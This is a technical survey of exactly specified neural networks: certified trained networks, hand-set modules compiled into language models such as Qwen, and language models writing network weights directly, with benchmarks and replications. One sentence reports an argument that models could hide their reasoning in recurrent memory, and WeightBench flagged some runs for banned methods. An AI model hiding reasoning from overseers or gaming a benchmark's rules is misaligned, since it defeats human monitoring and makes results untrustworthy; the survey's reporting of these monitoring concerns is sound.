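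Gerlach also compared ways of making the switch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one compact network, choosing all the gates after training gave 64.6% accuracy, while fixing them all partway through and training further gave 66.4%. More elaborate schedules did no better overall. Classifying photographs has no exact specification to check the circuit against. For a rule about bits, the finished circuit would be a list of logical conditions, which a solver could compare with the specification, as one did for the written chess network.

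The Transparent Explainable Logic Layer, or TELL, produces rules from ordinary weighted sums. It requires inputs of 0 or 1 and positive weights, while the bias can have either sign. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by Alessio Ragno, one of the layer's designers, gives the example

σ(5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5)

where σ is the S-shaped function that exceeds one half when its input is positive. The answer is yes if the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 2.5. Input x₁ manages this alone, and x₂ and x₃ manage it only together, so the rule is "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃". Because all the weights are positive, activating another input can never turn a yes into a no. The program that extracts the rule can therefore stop as soon as a combination is large enough.

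The weights do not need to be rounded. Changing 5 to 4.7 and each 2 to 1.9 does not change the rule, and the extracted rule agrees with the layer's yes-or-no decision on all eight inputs. The output is still approximate. It is about 0.82 for x₂ and x₃ together, which would matter if another layer used it without a cut-off. Some rules are also long in this form. "At least 10 of 20 inputs" needs only 20 equal weights, but it has 184,756 smallest combinations.

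Thresholds have the same tolerance, but only in one direction. In *NEWRON*, Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues (2021) describe a network for the rule that exactly two of six attributes equal 1, where each attribute is a whole number from 1 to 4. The network tests whether each attribute is less than 1.1, counts the successes, and checks that the count is more than 1.9 and less than 2.1. Since the attributes and the count are whole numbers, these tests mean "equals 1", "at least 2" and "at most 2", so the network computes the rule exactly. Rounding 1.1 to 1 would break the network, because no attribute is less than 1. To tidy the thresholds safely, a builder can move each to the midpoint between whole numbers, here 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

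### Transformers that convert to code

The Tracr compiler turns programs into transformers. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, went the other way, training transformers under restrictions that let a converter turn the trained model into Python. As in Tracr, every variable has its own place in the residual stream. Each attention head reads particular variables, uses a table that pairs each value at the reading position with one value to look for, and copies from a single position. The feedforward layers are lookup tables.

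All of these are choices from a list, so training assigns probabilities to the options and gradually brings each random choice closer to picking a single option. After training, the converter takes the most probable option for each choice. The Python program and the resulting transformer compute the same function, but that function may not be the intended rule.

On seven small tasks with inputs of at most 8 tokens (16 for the two bracket tasks), five programs scored above 99%. The program that lists tokens by frequency scored 75.7%. The sorting program was about 300 lines long and used a collection of learned heuristics. For example, one attention head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. A hand-written RASP program sorts with two layers and one head, while the best trained network used three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues note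 that exact programs exist within their restrictions for many of the tasks, but training fails to find them. Accuracy fell on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting it was more than 50 points below that of an ordinary transformer.

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extends the idea to continuous numbers. Attention only copies values, and small feedforward blocks, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic. A formula-searching program then finds an expression for each block. For the parity of two neighbouring bits x and y, the code that Zhang and colleagues print, with coefficients to two decimal places, multiplies out to approximately

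0.006 + 0.990x + 0.990y − 1.999xy

They simplify this to x + y − 2xy. The replacement is easy to justify here because there are only four possible inputs, and the formula gives the correct output for each (0, 1, 1 and 0).

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, after their outputs were rounded. On the other four, they scored 99% on adding binary numbers, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on a division task and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, solved 21 of the 24 tasks, but it can't handle tasks with continuous values. These are test scores, so even 100% doesn't prove that a program is correct on every input.

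### Trained networks proved correct

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) designed a graph network that they could check completely after training. Each point and each edge is always in one of a few fixed states. In every round, each point receives a message from exactly one neighbour. Numbers such as edge lengths are kept separate from the states. The network can use them only to choose between neighbours. It can only leave them unchanged, add 1 to them, or pass them along an edge to be added up.

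Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their network on graphs with at most 16 points, using records of each algorithm's intermediate steps. On six tasks, including shortest paths and the depth-first search that Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks failed at, the network was right on every test graph of up to 1,600 points. A standard graph network trained on the same data found the right shortest-path answer for 84.5% of the points in the largest graphs, but got no graph entirely right. Without the fixed states, their network did no better than the standard ones.

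The proof resembles the certificates for networks with hand-set weights. A point's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, so there are finitely many cases, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked them all. They also checked that the network selects the neighbour with the best number when states tie. Together these checks show that the trained network follows the algorithm on graphs of every size. They don't cover rounding in sums of edge lengths, which a builder can avoid by using whole numbers within float32's limit.

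This success depends on the records of intermediate steps. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on inputs and answers alone, the network never reached a perfect score, even on breadth-first search. It tended to use its states to number nodes by their distance from the starting point, and it failed when it ran out of states.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion obtained proofs with less guidance in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026). Their networks move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data shows what an expert program reads, writes and does next, but not its internal state. Networks trained on 25 binary additions, with numbers of at most three digits, correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two such numbers made up entirely of 1s takes about 50 million consecutive correct actions.

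In one version, each symbol selects a table of probabilities for the next state. Keeping only the most probable entry in each column turns the network into a finite automaton that acts on the grid. Papazov and colleagues matched the automaton's states with the phases of the expert's algorithm, checked every transition, and used induction to cover runs of any length. GPT-6 Astra generated all eight of these proofs, which cover addition, multiplication and an interpreter that can run any Turing machine on binary inputs.

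The training examples alone could not have guaranteed this. Papazov and colleagues built a false adder that works correctly on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It has 14 states, while the expert's adder has 11. Training usually did not produce such rules, even in networks large enough to hold them, and nobody has yet explained why. Training was less reliable on decimal arithmetic, where the version with probabilities could not fit even small training sets.

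The proofs apply to the automaton, and extending them to the original network requires another assumption. If each step leaks a probability of 10⁻⁷ to wrong states, then after 50 million steps less than 1% of the original probability has followed only correct transitions. The rest may return to the correct state, but the update has no activation function to force it back. Papazov and colleagues therefore assume that the total drift stays below a fixed bound, and they support this with tests. A builder who needs certainty can run the automaton instead of the network.

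A trained network can also be certified without having readable weights. *Sketchpad* (2026) certifies a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, for exact arithmetic that includes division, square roots and greatest common divisors. The certificate comes from enumerating cases with the trained weights, without first turning them into a formula.

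## Placing an exact module inside a learned model

When an exact rule covers only part of a task, a builder can set that part's weights by hand and train the rest. The hand-set part is a frozen module, meaning that training doesn't change its weights. One trained part turns raw input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into the module's inputs, and another may use the module's output. The module is still guaranteed to compute the rule exactly on the inputs it receives, but the guarantee doesn't cover the trained parts.

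### A perfect adder and a 99% reader

Suppose a trained network reads two handwritten 10-digit numbers and passes them to an adder whose weights were set by hand and which is exact for every pair. The network reads 99% of digits correctly. If its errors are independent, it reads all 20 digits correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In the other 18% of cases, the adder computes the exact sum of the wrong numbers. Errors seldom cancel, because the network would normally have to misread both digits in a column by opposite amounts. If the misreadings are random, this would produce the right total in fewer than one sum in ten thousand.

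If the errors cluster in badly written numbers, more pairs are read correctly, but never more than 99%. The share can't fall below 80%, because 20 digits with a 1% error rate each can cause errors in at most 20% of pairs. Improving the adder would not raise the share. If errors are independent, reading 99% of pairs correctly requires a reader that is right on about 99.95% of digits.

The sum gives no sign that a digit was wrong, but some rules can detect such errors. If the numbers belonged to bank cards, a hand-coded Luhn checksum would reject any reading of a valid number with exactly one wrong digit, and the system could ask for another picture.

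Training the reader through the module can also go wrong when each number has its own reader and the examples contain only pictures and correct sums. One reader could learn to report every digit too high by one and the other too low by one, so every sum would be right even though every reading was wrong. A single reader for both numbers can't do this, because when both numbers consist of the same repeated digit, any error in reading that digit adds up instead of cancelling.

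*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a small vision module lets the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B do arithmetic on handwritten digits. This arrangement needed about a hundredth as many worked examples as fine-tuning alone.

### Inputs that fall between the permitted values

An exact module may be guaranteed correct only for whole-number inputs, while the trained part that feeds it may output numbers such as 2.9. Rounding gives the module a whole number but blocks training. A small change in the trained part's weights normally doesn't change the rounded number, so the gradient is zero.

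*Sutra*, a programming language that compiles logical rules into networks, avoids the rounding. Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, represents true, unknown and false as 1, 0 and −1, and writes "a and b" as

½(a + b + ab − a² − b² + a²b²)

The formula is exact for all nine combinations of those values, but it can be wrong in between. For example, inputs of 0.5 and 0 give 0.125 instead of the minimum, 0. The formula is smooth, however, so the gradient can pass through it. Leonhart kept a set of rules fixed and trained the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) that the rules compare their inputs to. Accuracy on a five-class task rose from 18.7%, about chance, to 100%.

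### Equations as frozen modules

Scientists often know the form of an equation but not its constants. Sheneman (2026), in *The Neural Compiler*, turns such equations into frozen modules. The program for the pull of gravity on a pendulum, −(g/L) sin θ, is

```
(* (- 0 (/ g_L 1)) (sin theta))
```

where `g_L` is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. The compiler parses the program into a tree, splits it into single operations with a name for each intermediate result, converts suitable recursion into loops, and puts the operations in an order that respects their dependencies. The module then runs them one by one, using PyTorch's own routines. The language has 51 operations, including matrix multiplication.

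The module can contain a sine only because it calls PyTorch's sine function instead of building one from weighted sums, so it is not a written network in the sense used so far.

Sheneman proves that the module returns the same value as the program on its "safe domain", where no step divides by zero or takes an undefined root or logarithm. The proof includes PyTorch's rounding, so the module matches the program as PyTorch would run it, not the formula over the real numbers. A second theorem shows that the module's gradients are correct except where the program switches branches, at a kink such as the one in |x| at 0, or where a matrix operation breaks down. Outside these exceptions, a trained network placed before the module receives the right gradient through it. A third theorem guarantees correct answers outside the training data if the trained part has converged to the true mapping, which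 is the difficult part for the digit reader.

In the experiments, Sheneman froze the equations and trained only their constants. For comparison he used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), in which an ordinary network approximates the solution and training adds a penalty when the output violates the equation. The network can accept some penalty in exchange for a better fit to the data. The errors in the recovered constants were as follows:

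| Constant | Compiled equation | Hand-coded equation | PINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast heat spreads | 0.00% | 0.00% | 92.7% |
| Pendulum, g/L | 0.08% | 0.08% | 41.1% |
| Pendulum, damping | 0.17% | 0.17% | 16.1% |
| Predators and prey, worst of four rates | 1.08% | 1.08% | 7.79% |

The comparison overstates the compiler's advantage. Sheneman did not tune the PINNs, and warns that tuned ones might do better. In the heat experiment, the data came from 50 different starting temperatures along a rod, but the PINN's only inputs were position and time. If Sheneman trained it on all 50 together, no setting of its weights could have fitted them. The compiled model's prediction error was about 10⁻¹⁵, smaller than real measurements would allow, which suggests that the data came from the same formula the model computes.

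Equations that Sheneman coded by hand in PyTorch did exactly as well as the compiled ones in every experiment, but the compiler can produce modules from text and join them automatically. Exact modules can form long chains, whereas errors in trained approximations can grow at each step. One such chain squares x, adds 1 and cubes the result. At x = 2, the last step receives 5, and an error of 0.1 in that input changes the output by about 7.5. At x = 8, it receives 65, and the same error changes the output by about 1,270. For trained approximations of this chain, Sheneman measured a mean squared error of 1,400 inside the training range and 5.9 billion on a range four times as wide. The compiled chain and a chain of ordinary hand-coded functions both had no error, so the automation is useful mainly when a program, perhaps a language model, has to generate and test many formulas.

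Fixing an equation's form doesn't guarantee that training will find its constants. Training found constants within 1% of their true values for 13 of 15 physics formulas. Gradient descent got stuck on the other two, which describe an oscillator and a relativistic effect near the speed of light.

A worse problem appeared when a trained network supplied part of the same equation. In one pendulum experiment the module contained only gravity, and a network with access to the angle and the speed learned the rest. Training settled on 5.16 for g/L instead of 9.81. The data can't determine this number, because for any k

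−k sin θ + [(k − g/L) sin θ − b × speed]

equals the true acceleration, and the network can learn everything in the square brackets. The combined model still predicted the motion far better than a purely trained network, so its accuracy gave no warning about the constant. A builder could remove the ambiguity by giving the network only the speed, provided the data include different angles at the same speed. In a heat experiment where the unknown part depended only on position, the learned constant was off by about 4%.

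For programs with branches, *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) compiles an interpreter once and supplies each program as data. Gradients pass through the interpreter to the program's constants, and in 171 test runs they matched the gradients from direct compilation. However, a constant that only selects a branch receives no gradient. In "if x < α then βx, otherwise γx", training can adjust β and γ but not α.

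### Modules that write a language model's tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so a module can take over for the tokens it can compute. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) attaches transformers compiled with Tracr to ordinary language models. At each step, the language model gives every token a value strictly between 0 and 1. The compiled module gives its answer a 1 and every other token a 0, and a switch β multiplies the module's values by 1 or 0. The system then writes the token with the highest value, which is the module's answer when β = 1 and the language model's top choice when β = 0.

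In their example, a language model working alone computes 364425 − 216582 as 148843, and the subtraction module corrects this to 147843. The module can't correct a language model that has set up the wrong subtraction, or a switch that is off when it should be on.

Weng and colleagues tested numbers of 1 to 40 digits. A model they fine-tuned on numbers of 10 to 20 digits did worse on shorter and longer ones, while the combined system was close to perfect both inside and outside that range. The specification of some modules, including the one for parity, rests on weaker evidence, because a language model proposed 20 programs for each module and the toolkit kept those that agreed with a set of examples.

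Papailiopoulos attaches modules that stay off until a task needs them, and while they are off, the original model's output is bit-for-bit unchanged. A calculator module raised accuracy on multiplying four- or five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. The model learns when to use a module through training. Reinforcement learning with the modules attached brought the model Qwen3-0.6B to 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68% for reinforcement learning alone. Moving the modules to another language model required new input and output connections, although the rules inside stayed the same.

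### A processor in front of Qwen

In *Qwenputer*, Agrawal (2026) compiled a whole processor, rather than one module per rule, into 11 layers and put them in front of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model. The processor follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions, and can run programs written in C.

Its memory uses a part that Qwen already has. Three quarters of Qwen's attention layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, each of which keeps a fixed-size table of numbers. At every token, the layer multiplies the whole table by a gate between 0 and 1, then moves one entry towards a new value by a fraction called the write strength. Suppose an entry holds 6 and the layer writes 9. A gate of 0.9 would first reduce the 6 to 5.4. With a gate of 1, a write strength of ½ gives 7.5. With the gate and the write strength both at 1 and a one-hot address, the layer replaces the 6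 with 9 and leaves all other rows unchanged, like a write to a computer's memory.

Qwen calls the added layers in the format it learned for calling tools. It writes a request, the added layers do the calculation, and their result appears where a tool's reply would normally go. Each processor instruction takes a few generated tokens, which name a memory row, give the value to store there and end the instruction. A driver program outside the model loads the processor's basic software and keeps these tokens from reaching Qwen's own layers.

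The processor passed the official RISC-V tests and ran 18 million instructions without an error. That is strong evidence, but no certificate covers all programs. On three sets of arithmetic questions, Agrawal reports these scores:

| Questions | Qwen alone | With the built-in processor | With Python as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
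| Longer chains of both | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

Each set has only 40 questions, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), so the last two columns differ by a single question in every row. The remaining errors probably come from Qwen's requests or how it uses the replies. *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026) adds that Qwen did better without the processor on some long calculations, because when it had the processor it kept re-checking exact results until it ran out of tokens.

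Several similar projects followed within weeks. Agrawal's QwenPU adds a unit that works on whole lists of numbers, and it can run a small story-writing model as a C program. Another developer compiled a parallel processor (qwenGPU) and a file system (qwenFS) into Qwen models, and dbreunig's *nesformer* did the same with the processor of the NES games console.

### An exact copy of an unexplained network

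QwenPU is slow because it executes the story-writing model instruction by instruction. Chawla and Dhiman's LM² avoids this by compiling a small model's calculations directly into Qwen3.5-0.8B. This is difficult because Qwen runs in bfloat16, which can't represent every whole number above 256, and the sums inside an ordinary trained network don't stay within that limit.

Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained the small model under restrictions. Each hidden unit is a threshold unit that tests whether a whole-number sum z reaches θ, so the compiler can use the earlier step formula:

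relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

If z ranges from ℓ to u, the largest number in this formula is u − θ + 1. A mirrored version that tests for z < θ has θ − ℓ as its largest number. The two add up to u − ℓ + 1, so if u − ℓ is at most 511, at least one of them is at most 256 and the compiler can use that version. In the first layer, 24 inputs each contribute a whole number from −7 to 7, so the sum has a range of at most 24 × 14 = 336. In the next two layers, the weights are −1, 0 or 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per unit. The final scores stay between −128 and 128, so the difference between any two is also at most 256.

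The specification here is a version of the trained model that uses only whole numbers. The compiled copy matched it in runs of 300 characters, both alone and after a conversation. These runs check the compiled system only on samples, but the limits on the sums hold for every input. The copy also reproduces the variation in the stories exactly, because that variation comes from a fixed table of score adjustments that repeats every 128 characters.

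Exactness doesn't improve the original model. It predicts the next character of text correctly 76% of the time, and its stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences. No one has described what its 6,400 hidden units compute together, except by giving the 5.7 million whole-number weights that define them. Unlike the Luhn network, which is specified by a rule that a person can state, LM² has only another network as its specification.

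Qwen also still controls when the story writer is called. It outputs yes or no for whether a message requests a story, and its output was correct for 56 of 60 messages. In the other four cases, it wrongly sent the story writer requests for a haiku, a limerick and the history of the Eiffel Tower, and a question about a story the user had already read.

### Compared with calling a program

A language model can also call an ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter, and read its output. In Agrawal's tests, this was as accurate for arithmetic as the built-in processor. Both methods fail when the model sends the wrong request or misuses the answer. Any reason to prefer a built-in module must therefore be something other than accuracy.

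The module is distributed with the model's weights, so nobody has to set up a separate interpreter or service, although the processor and LM² still need a driver program to manage the hand-over. Modules like those of Weng and colleagues also work with language models too small to write code, down to 60 million parameters. Gradients can pass through a module such as a compiled equation, so the parts around it can learn from errors in the final answer. An ordinary tool call blocks the gradient, as does a request that Qwen writes as discrete tokens.

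Built-in modules can take up a lot of space. Qwen with its processor occupies 18.8 GB, whereas Qwen's four billion parameters alone would need about 8 GB at two bytes each. LM² takes 18.1 GB, although Qwen3.5-0.8B alone would need less than 2 GB. To make room for the story writer, Chawla and Dhiman widened the residual stream from 1,024 to 5,632 numbers and padded Qwen's own matrices with zeros to match.

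Speed depends on the design. Weng and colleagues found their small modules more efficient than calling a tool, but a processor that needs several passes through 11 layers for one instruction is far slower than the chip it runs on. LM² writes 85 to 90 characters per second on one graphics processor if it skips Qwen's layers during a story. An earlier version that ran every layer wrote about seven.

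An ordinary program is also easier to replace. Its owner can correct it without touching the language model, while changing a compiled module means merging the weights again and repeating the tests. Merging can also change the host model's output, because wider matrices change the rounding in its sums. With LM², Qwen3.5-0.8B gave the same continuation as before the merge on 15 of 16 prompts, but the larger Qwen3.5-4B did so on only 11.

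A tool call also produces a request and a reply that people can log. A built-in processor keeps its working values in the model's recurrent memory, which people need special software to read. Agrawal argues that language models with such memory could learn to hide their reasoning there, but also that compiled modules could serve as monitors that the models can't tamper with.

Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could run on the same machine and be updated independently. They have no measurements showing that their version is faster or uses fewer resources. If an interpreter is available and the surrounding parts don't need gradients, calling the interpreter is simpler.

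## Letting a language model write the weights

A language model that writes software can also write weights, either as numbers in its reply or through a short program that fills in the weight matrices. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues named this practice "weight-space programming" in their post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026). They use the term for writing new networks, reading trained ones to find out what they do, and editing them. Writing new networks is the most relevant to exact rules because it starts from a description of the task instead of a trained network.

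### Game networks in a single reply

Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for networks that play three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a small grid. Astra received each game's rules and source code but no training data, and it couldn't run code or watch its networks play. It had to give all the weights in one reply, 20,486 of them for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks.

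The first layer of the Breakout network has two units that detect the ball's direction and four that calculate where it will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls. For example, a ball five rows above the paddle in column 3, moving right one column per row, will land in column 8. The second layer then steers the paddle there. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that only 815 of the network's weights are nonzero. Weights of 200 to 1,000 drive the decision units fully on or fully off, so they behave like threshold units.

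For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method of learning by trial and error. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the average scores from the original post:

| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
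| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The huge margin on Breakout is partly due to a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite another group's tuned PPO, which scored about 679 on MinAtar Breakout, although the two set-ups may differ.

Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9 × 9 board. This time it could use Python and run the network on practice games up to 50 times. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the network Astra wrote without any practice runs won 26–43% of its games against a PPO network of the same size. The network it wrote using all 50 runs won 70–79%.

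The reading and editing results drew more attention. Astra named the game that each of four trained networks played. It also edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped Qwen from getting stuck in loops but gave it no new mathematical knowledge. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the post reporting these results mixes different techniques. Astra read the game networks as raw numbers with no tools, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs and could run the model on practice problems. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the two kinds of experiment deserve separate treatment.

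### Could a person have done it?

Takehi and colleagues say Astra's abilities go well beyond what they would expect from humans. Goedecke (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, arguing that a smart human researcher could do every task in their post. On writing weights, he notes that people already know how to turn a simple program into a network, and that some have done it unaided. He compares the skill to writing machine code directly, which is impressive, though programmers get better results by writing source code and compiling it. Similarly, he expects training to remain the best way to set a model's weights.

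He is right that the method isn't new. Threshold units go back to McCulloch and Pitts, and a competent person could wire the Breakout plan the same way. But a person would normally test the result and fix mistakes, while Astra got thousands of weights right without running anything. For someone who needs an exact network, how often the writer's first attempt is right and how much work it takes to check matter more than whether the writer is superhuman.

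Maier sorts the post's eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. He counts the written networks among the measured results, since each game score is an average over 1,000 episodes, but he says they demonstrate compiling a hand-designed program into weights. They are not evidence that Astra understands trained weights. He puts most of the reading results in a weaker group because they rest on three or four correct answers. He also notes that the post doesn't compare each written network with the same strategy in ordinary code, and that it includes only one network per game.

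### Replications with repeated runs and new games

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, supplied both. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. Astra averaged 66 on Asterix, better than in the original post, but reached only 26 on Seaquest, about half the original score.

Astra was tested on two invented versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down, to check whether it was recalling a network from its training data. A network written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these. The networks Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both, so Astra must have worked from the rules in the prompt.

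They also asked each language model to write its strategy as a Python program. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two thirds as much as its programs, but the gap was far wider for models from July 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its networks scored about 31. Language models could therefore write good strategies a generation before they could turn them into weights.

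Two language models then translated Astra's Breakout network back into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, and both followed the plan Astra had described when it wrote the weights. The network seems to implement that plan correctly, so its lower score probably comes from the plan itself, which ignores the bricks.

Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that every network it wrote from nothing was a known controller in the form of weights. In CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Opus wrote a single hidden unit that computes

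1.0 × position + 1.7 × speed + 19 × angle + 3.5 × turning speed

and pushes right or left according to the sign. Only six of the network's 4,610 parameters are not zero, and it achieved the maximum score. Opus did badly on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing itself upright, because the simple rule it derived is slow. Its two working networks scored −173 and −283, compared with −91 for PPO after only 100,000 steps. (A third attempt used up its output limit before it gave any weights.) When Opus could test its network on 25 batches of episodes and revise it, the score rose to −83.

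### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 such tasks in five groups. Each task is scored from 0 to 1 on how well the model did it, with a penalty if an edit damages other abilities. A 10% drop in those abilities lowers the score by 20%. Large edits and heavy use of test runs can each reduce it by up to another 10%. The tasks run in a sandbox monitored for banned methods such as gradient descent.

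| Group | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (on 9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing from zero | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Opus averaged 0.535 over the five groups. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, Opus averaged 0.546 and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.568. The writing tasks separated strong models from weak ones the most. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.569 on them, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.369 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored zero. On impossible edits, the Claude models did no better than guessing.

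The scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that the monitor flagged, including 11 of Opus's 77, and had not yet reviewed the flagged runs. The writing tasks include playing Breakout and Go, and moving a logic circuit from a small network into a language model. Scores on these tasks measure performance, so 0.829 doesn't mean that 83% of the written networks were exact.

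### Writing, testing and shrinking

Mehta and colleagues gave a language model rules to implement and let it revise its work. Each run started with a Python file containing a small transformer and an empty function for setting its weights. The instructions banned training, fitting and any calculation of the answer outside the network, but allowed hard-coded constants and changes to the architecture. In each of 30 to 50 rounds, the model wrote a network and received the network's accuracy on the same 200 examples.

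The software couldn't fully enforce the bans, so another language model audited the results. Mehta and colleagues also reran each weight-writing program on altered task data and confirmed that the weights stayed the same. This would have exposed a program that fitted its weights to the examples.

Opus 5.5 wrote the 26 networks with perfect test scores this way, two for each of 13 tasks such as multiplication, sorting and putting dates into a standard format. Most implement a known algorithm. For example, one network for edit distance (the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string into another) uses one block for each row of the table used in the standard algorithm.

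On average, accuracy reached 99% within the first tenth of the rounds. Opus spent the rest shrinking the networks from about 3,400 parameters to about 200. Sonnet and Haiku were about as accurate but much worse at shrinking the networks. The smallest network with a perfect score on the 200 examples had a median of 166 parameters across Opus's runs, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet and 100,000 for Haiku. A smaller network isn't always easier to read, as the two divisor networks showed.

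Shrinking the network can also introduce errors that go unnoticed. If a change makes the network fail on one input in a thousand, it still has an 82% chance of a perfect score on the 200 examples. The final test on 2,000 new examples would have an 86% chance of revealing the error. Even a perfect score on that test is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to 0.15%, so it is no guarantee, as Mehta and colleagues warn. A builder who lets a model shrink a network needs a certificate for the final version, since a proof about an earlier version no longer applies.

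### Thirty rules that no model had seen

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified or bounded 15 networks, but these implement mostly familiar rules, which a language model might have memorized. They therefore generated 30 new specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars with weeks of five to ten days, and five invented tax schedules. For each specification, a separate session of Opus 5.5 wrote a Python program that builds the network's weights. The program could do arithmetic on the specification but could not run the network, fit it or search for weights. The first version each session saved was final.

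All the check-digit schemes, routing tables and calendars, 25 of the 30, were exact. Their certificates hold for every order of addition and cover up to 10¹⁴ inputs for a check-digit scheme and about 292,000 dates for a calendar.

The sessions produced similar designs. All ten check-digit networks use a comb, like the one for the Luhn rule. Six of the routing networks give each route an output weight of 2 to the power of its prefix length. If an address matches routes with prefixes of 8, 12 and 20 bits, their ports receive 256, 4,096 and 1,048,576 points. Each power of two is larger than all the smaller ones added together, so the port with the longest matching prefix always gets the most points, as the rule requires.

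Bhattacharjee and colleagues expected mistakes in derived constants, like the one that shifted every date by a day in the first day-of-week network. None occurred, because the sessions calculated every constant from the specification in Python rather than recalling it from memory.

For whole-dollar incomes up to $2 million, each of the five tax networks had a largest error between 7 and 11 cents, within the $1 limit set in advance. Only one has a proof that its error stays within $1 regardless of the order of addition. Better weights alone might not make the networks exact to the cent. Counted in cents, a tax bill above $167,772.16 exceeds 2²⁴, so a single float32 output can't represent every such amount exactly. A builder who needs exact cents could use 64-bit numbers or separate outputs for dollars and cents.

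Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Willison ran on a laptop, passed 23 of the 30 when it could not run code. It passed 25 with a higher reasoning limit, a less compressed version of the model, and up to two chances to correct Python errors. Those 25 were 20 exact networks and all five tax schedules, which passed under the $1 rule. By the same rule, Opus passed all 30, with 25 exact networks. In the second attempt, Qwen failed four of the five calendars, reaching the reasoning limit each time.

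These results show that a strong model can apply known designs to new details, but all the rules were of familiar kinds. The prompt also mentioned a table for each digit as an example of permitted arithmetic, which is a hint toward the right construction for checksums. Mehta and colleagues wrote transformers but did not certify them, and the certification by Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not cover any transformers.

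### Tasks without a known rule

A checksum's specification determines the right answer for every number, including those nobody has tried. Handwriting has no such specification, because whether a mark is a 7 depends on how people read it, and the only record of that is a collection of labelled images. A language model can still write rules that approximate the task, and tests can estimate how often they fail, but without an independent rule to compare the network with, nobody can prove it exact.

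Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it access to the images. The network's first layer detects strokes, loops and ink in particular regions, and its second compares the results with several imagined versions of each digit. Its accuracy averaged 49.6% over three runs, well above guessing. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same architecture reached 96.7%.

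In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 up to 50 rounds to write the 5,994 weights of a different digit network. After each round, Claude saw the network's error, its accuracy and a table of which digits it confused, all measured on 10,000 training images. The rules banned fitting, regression and search. Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on separate test images, about the same as 50 steps of gradient descent.

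In the best run, Claude began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates, which scored 71%. Adding detectors for features such as corners raised the score to 83%. Claude then spent several rounds measuring how strokes appear in the training images and rebuilt the classifier from those measurements, which raised the score to 89%. The remaining improvement came from small adjustments. In all, Claude used 22 of the 50 rounds for measurements.

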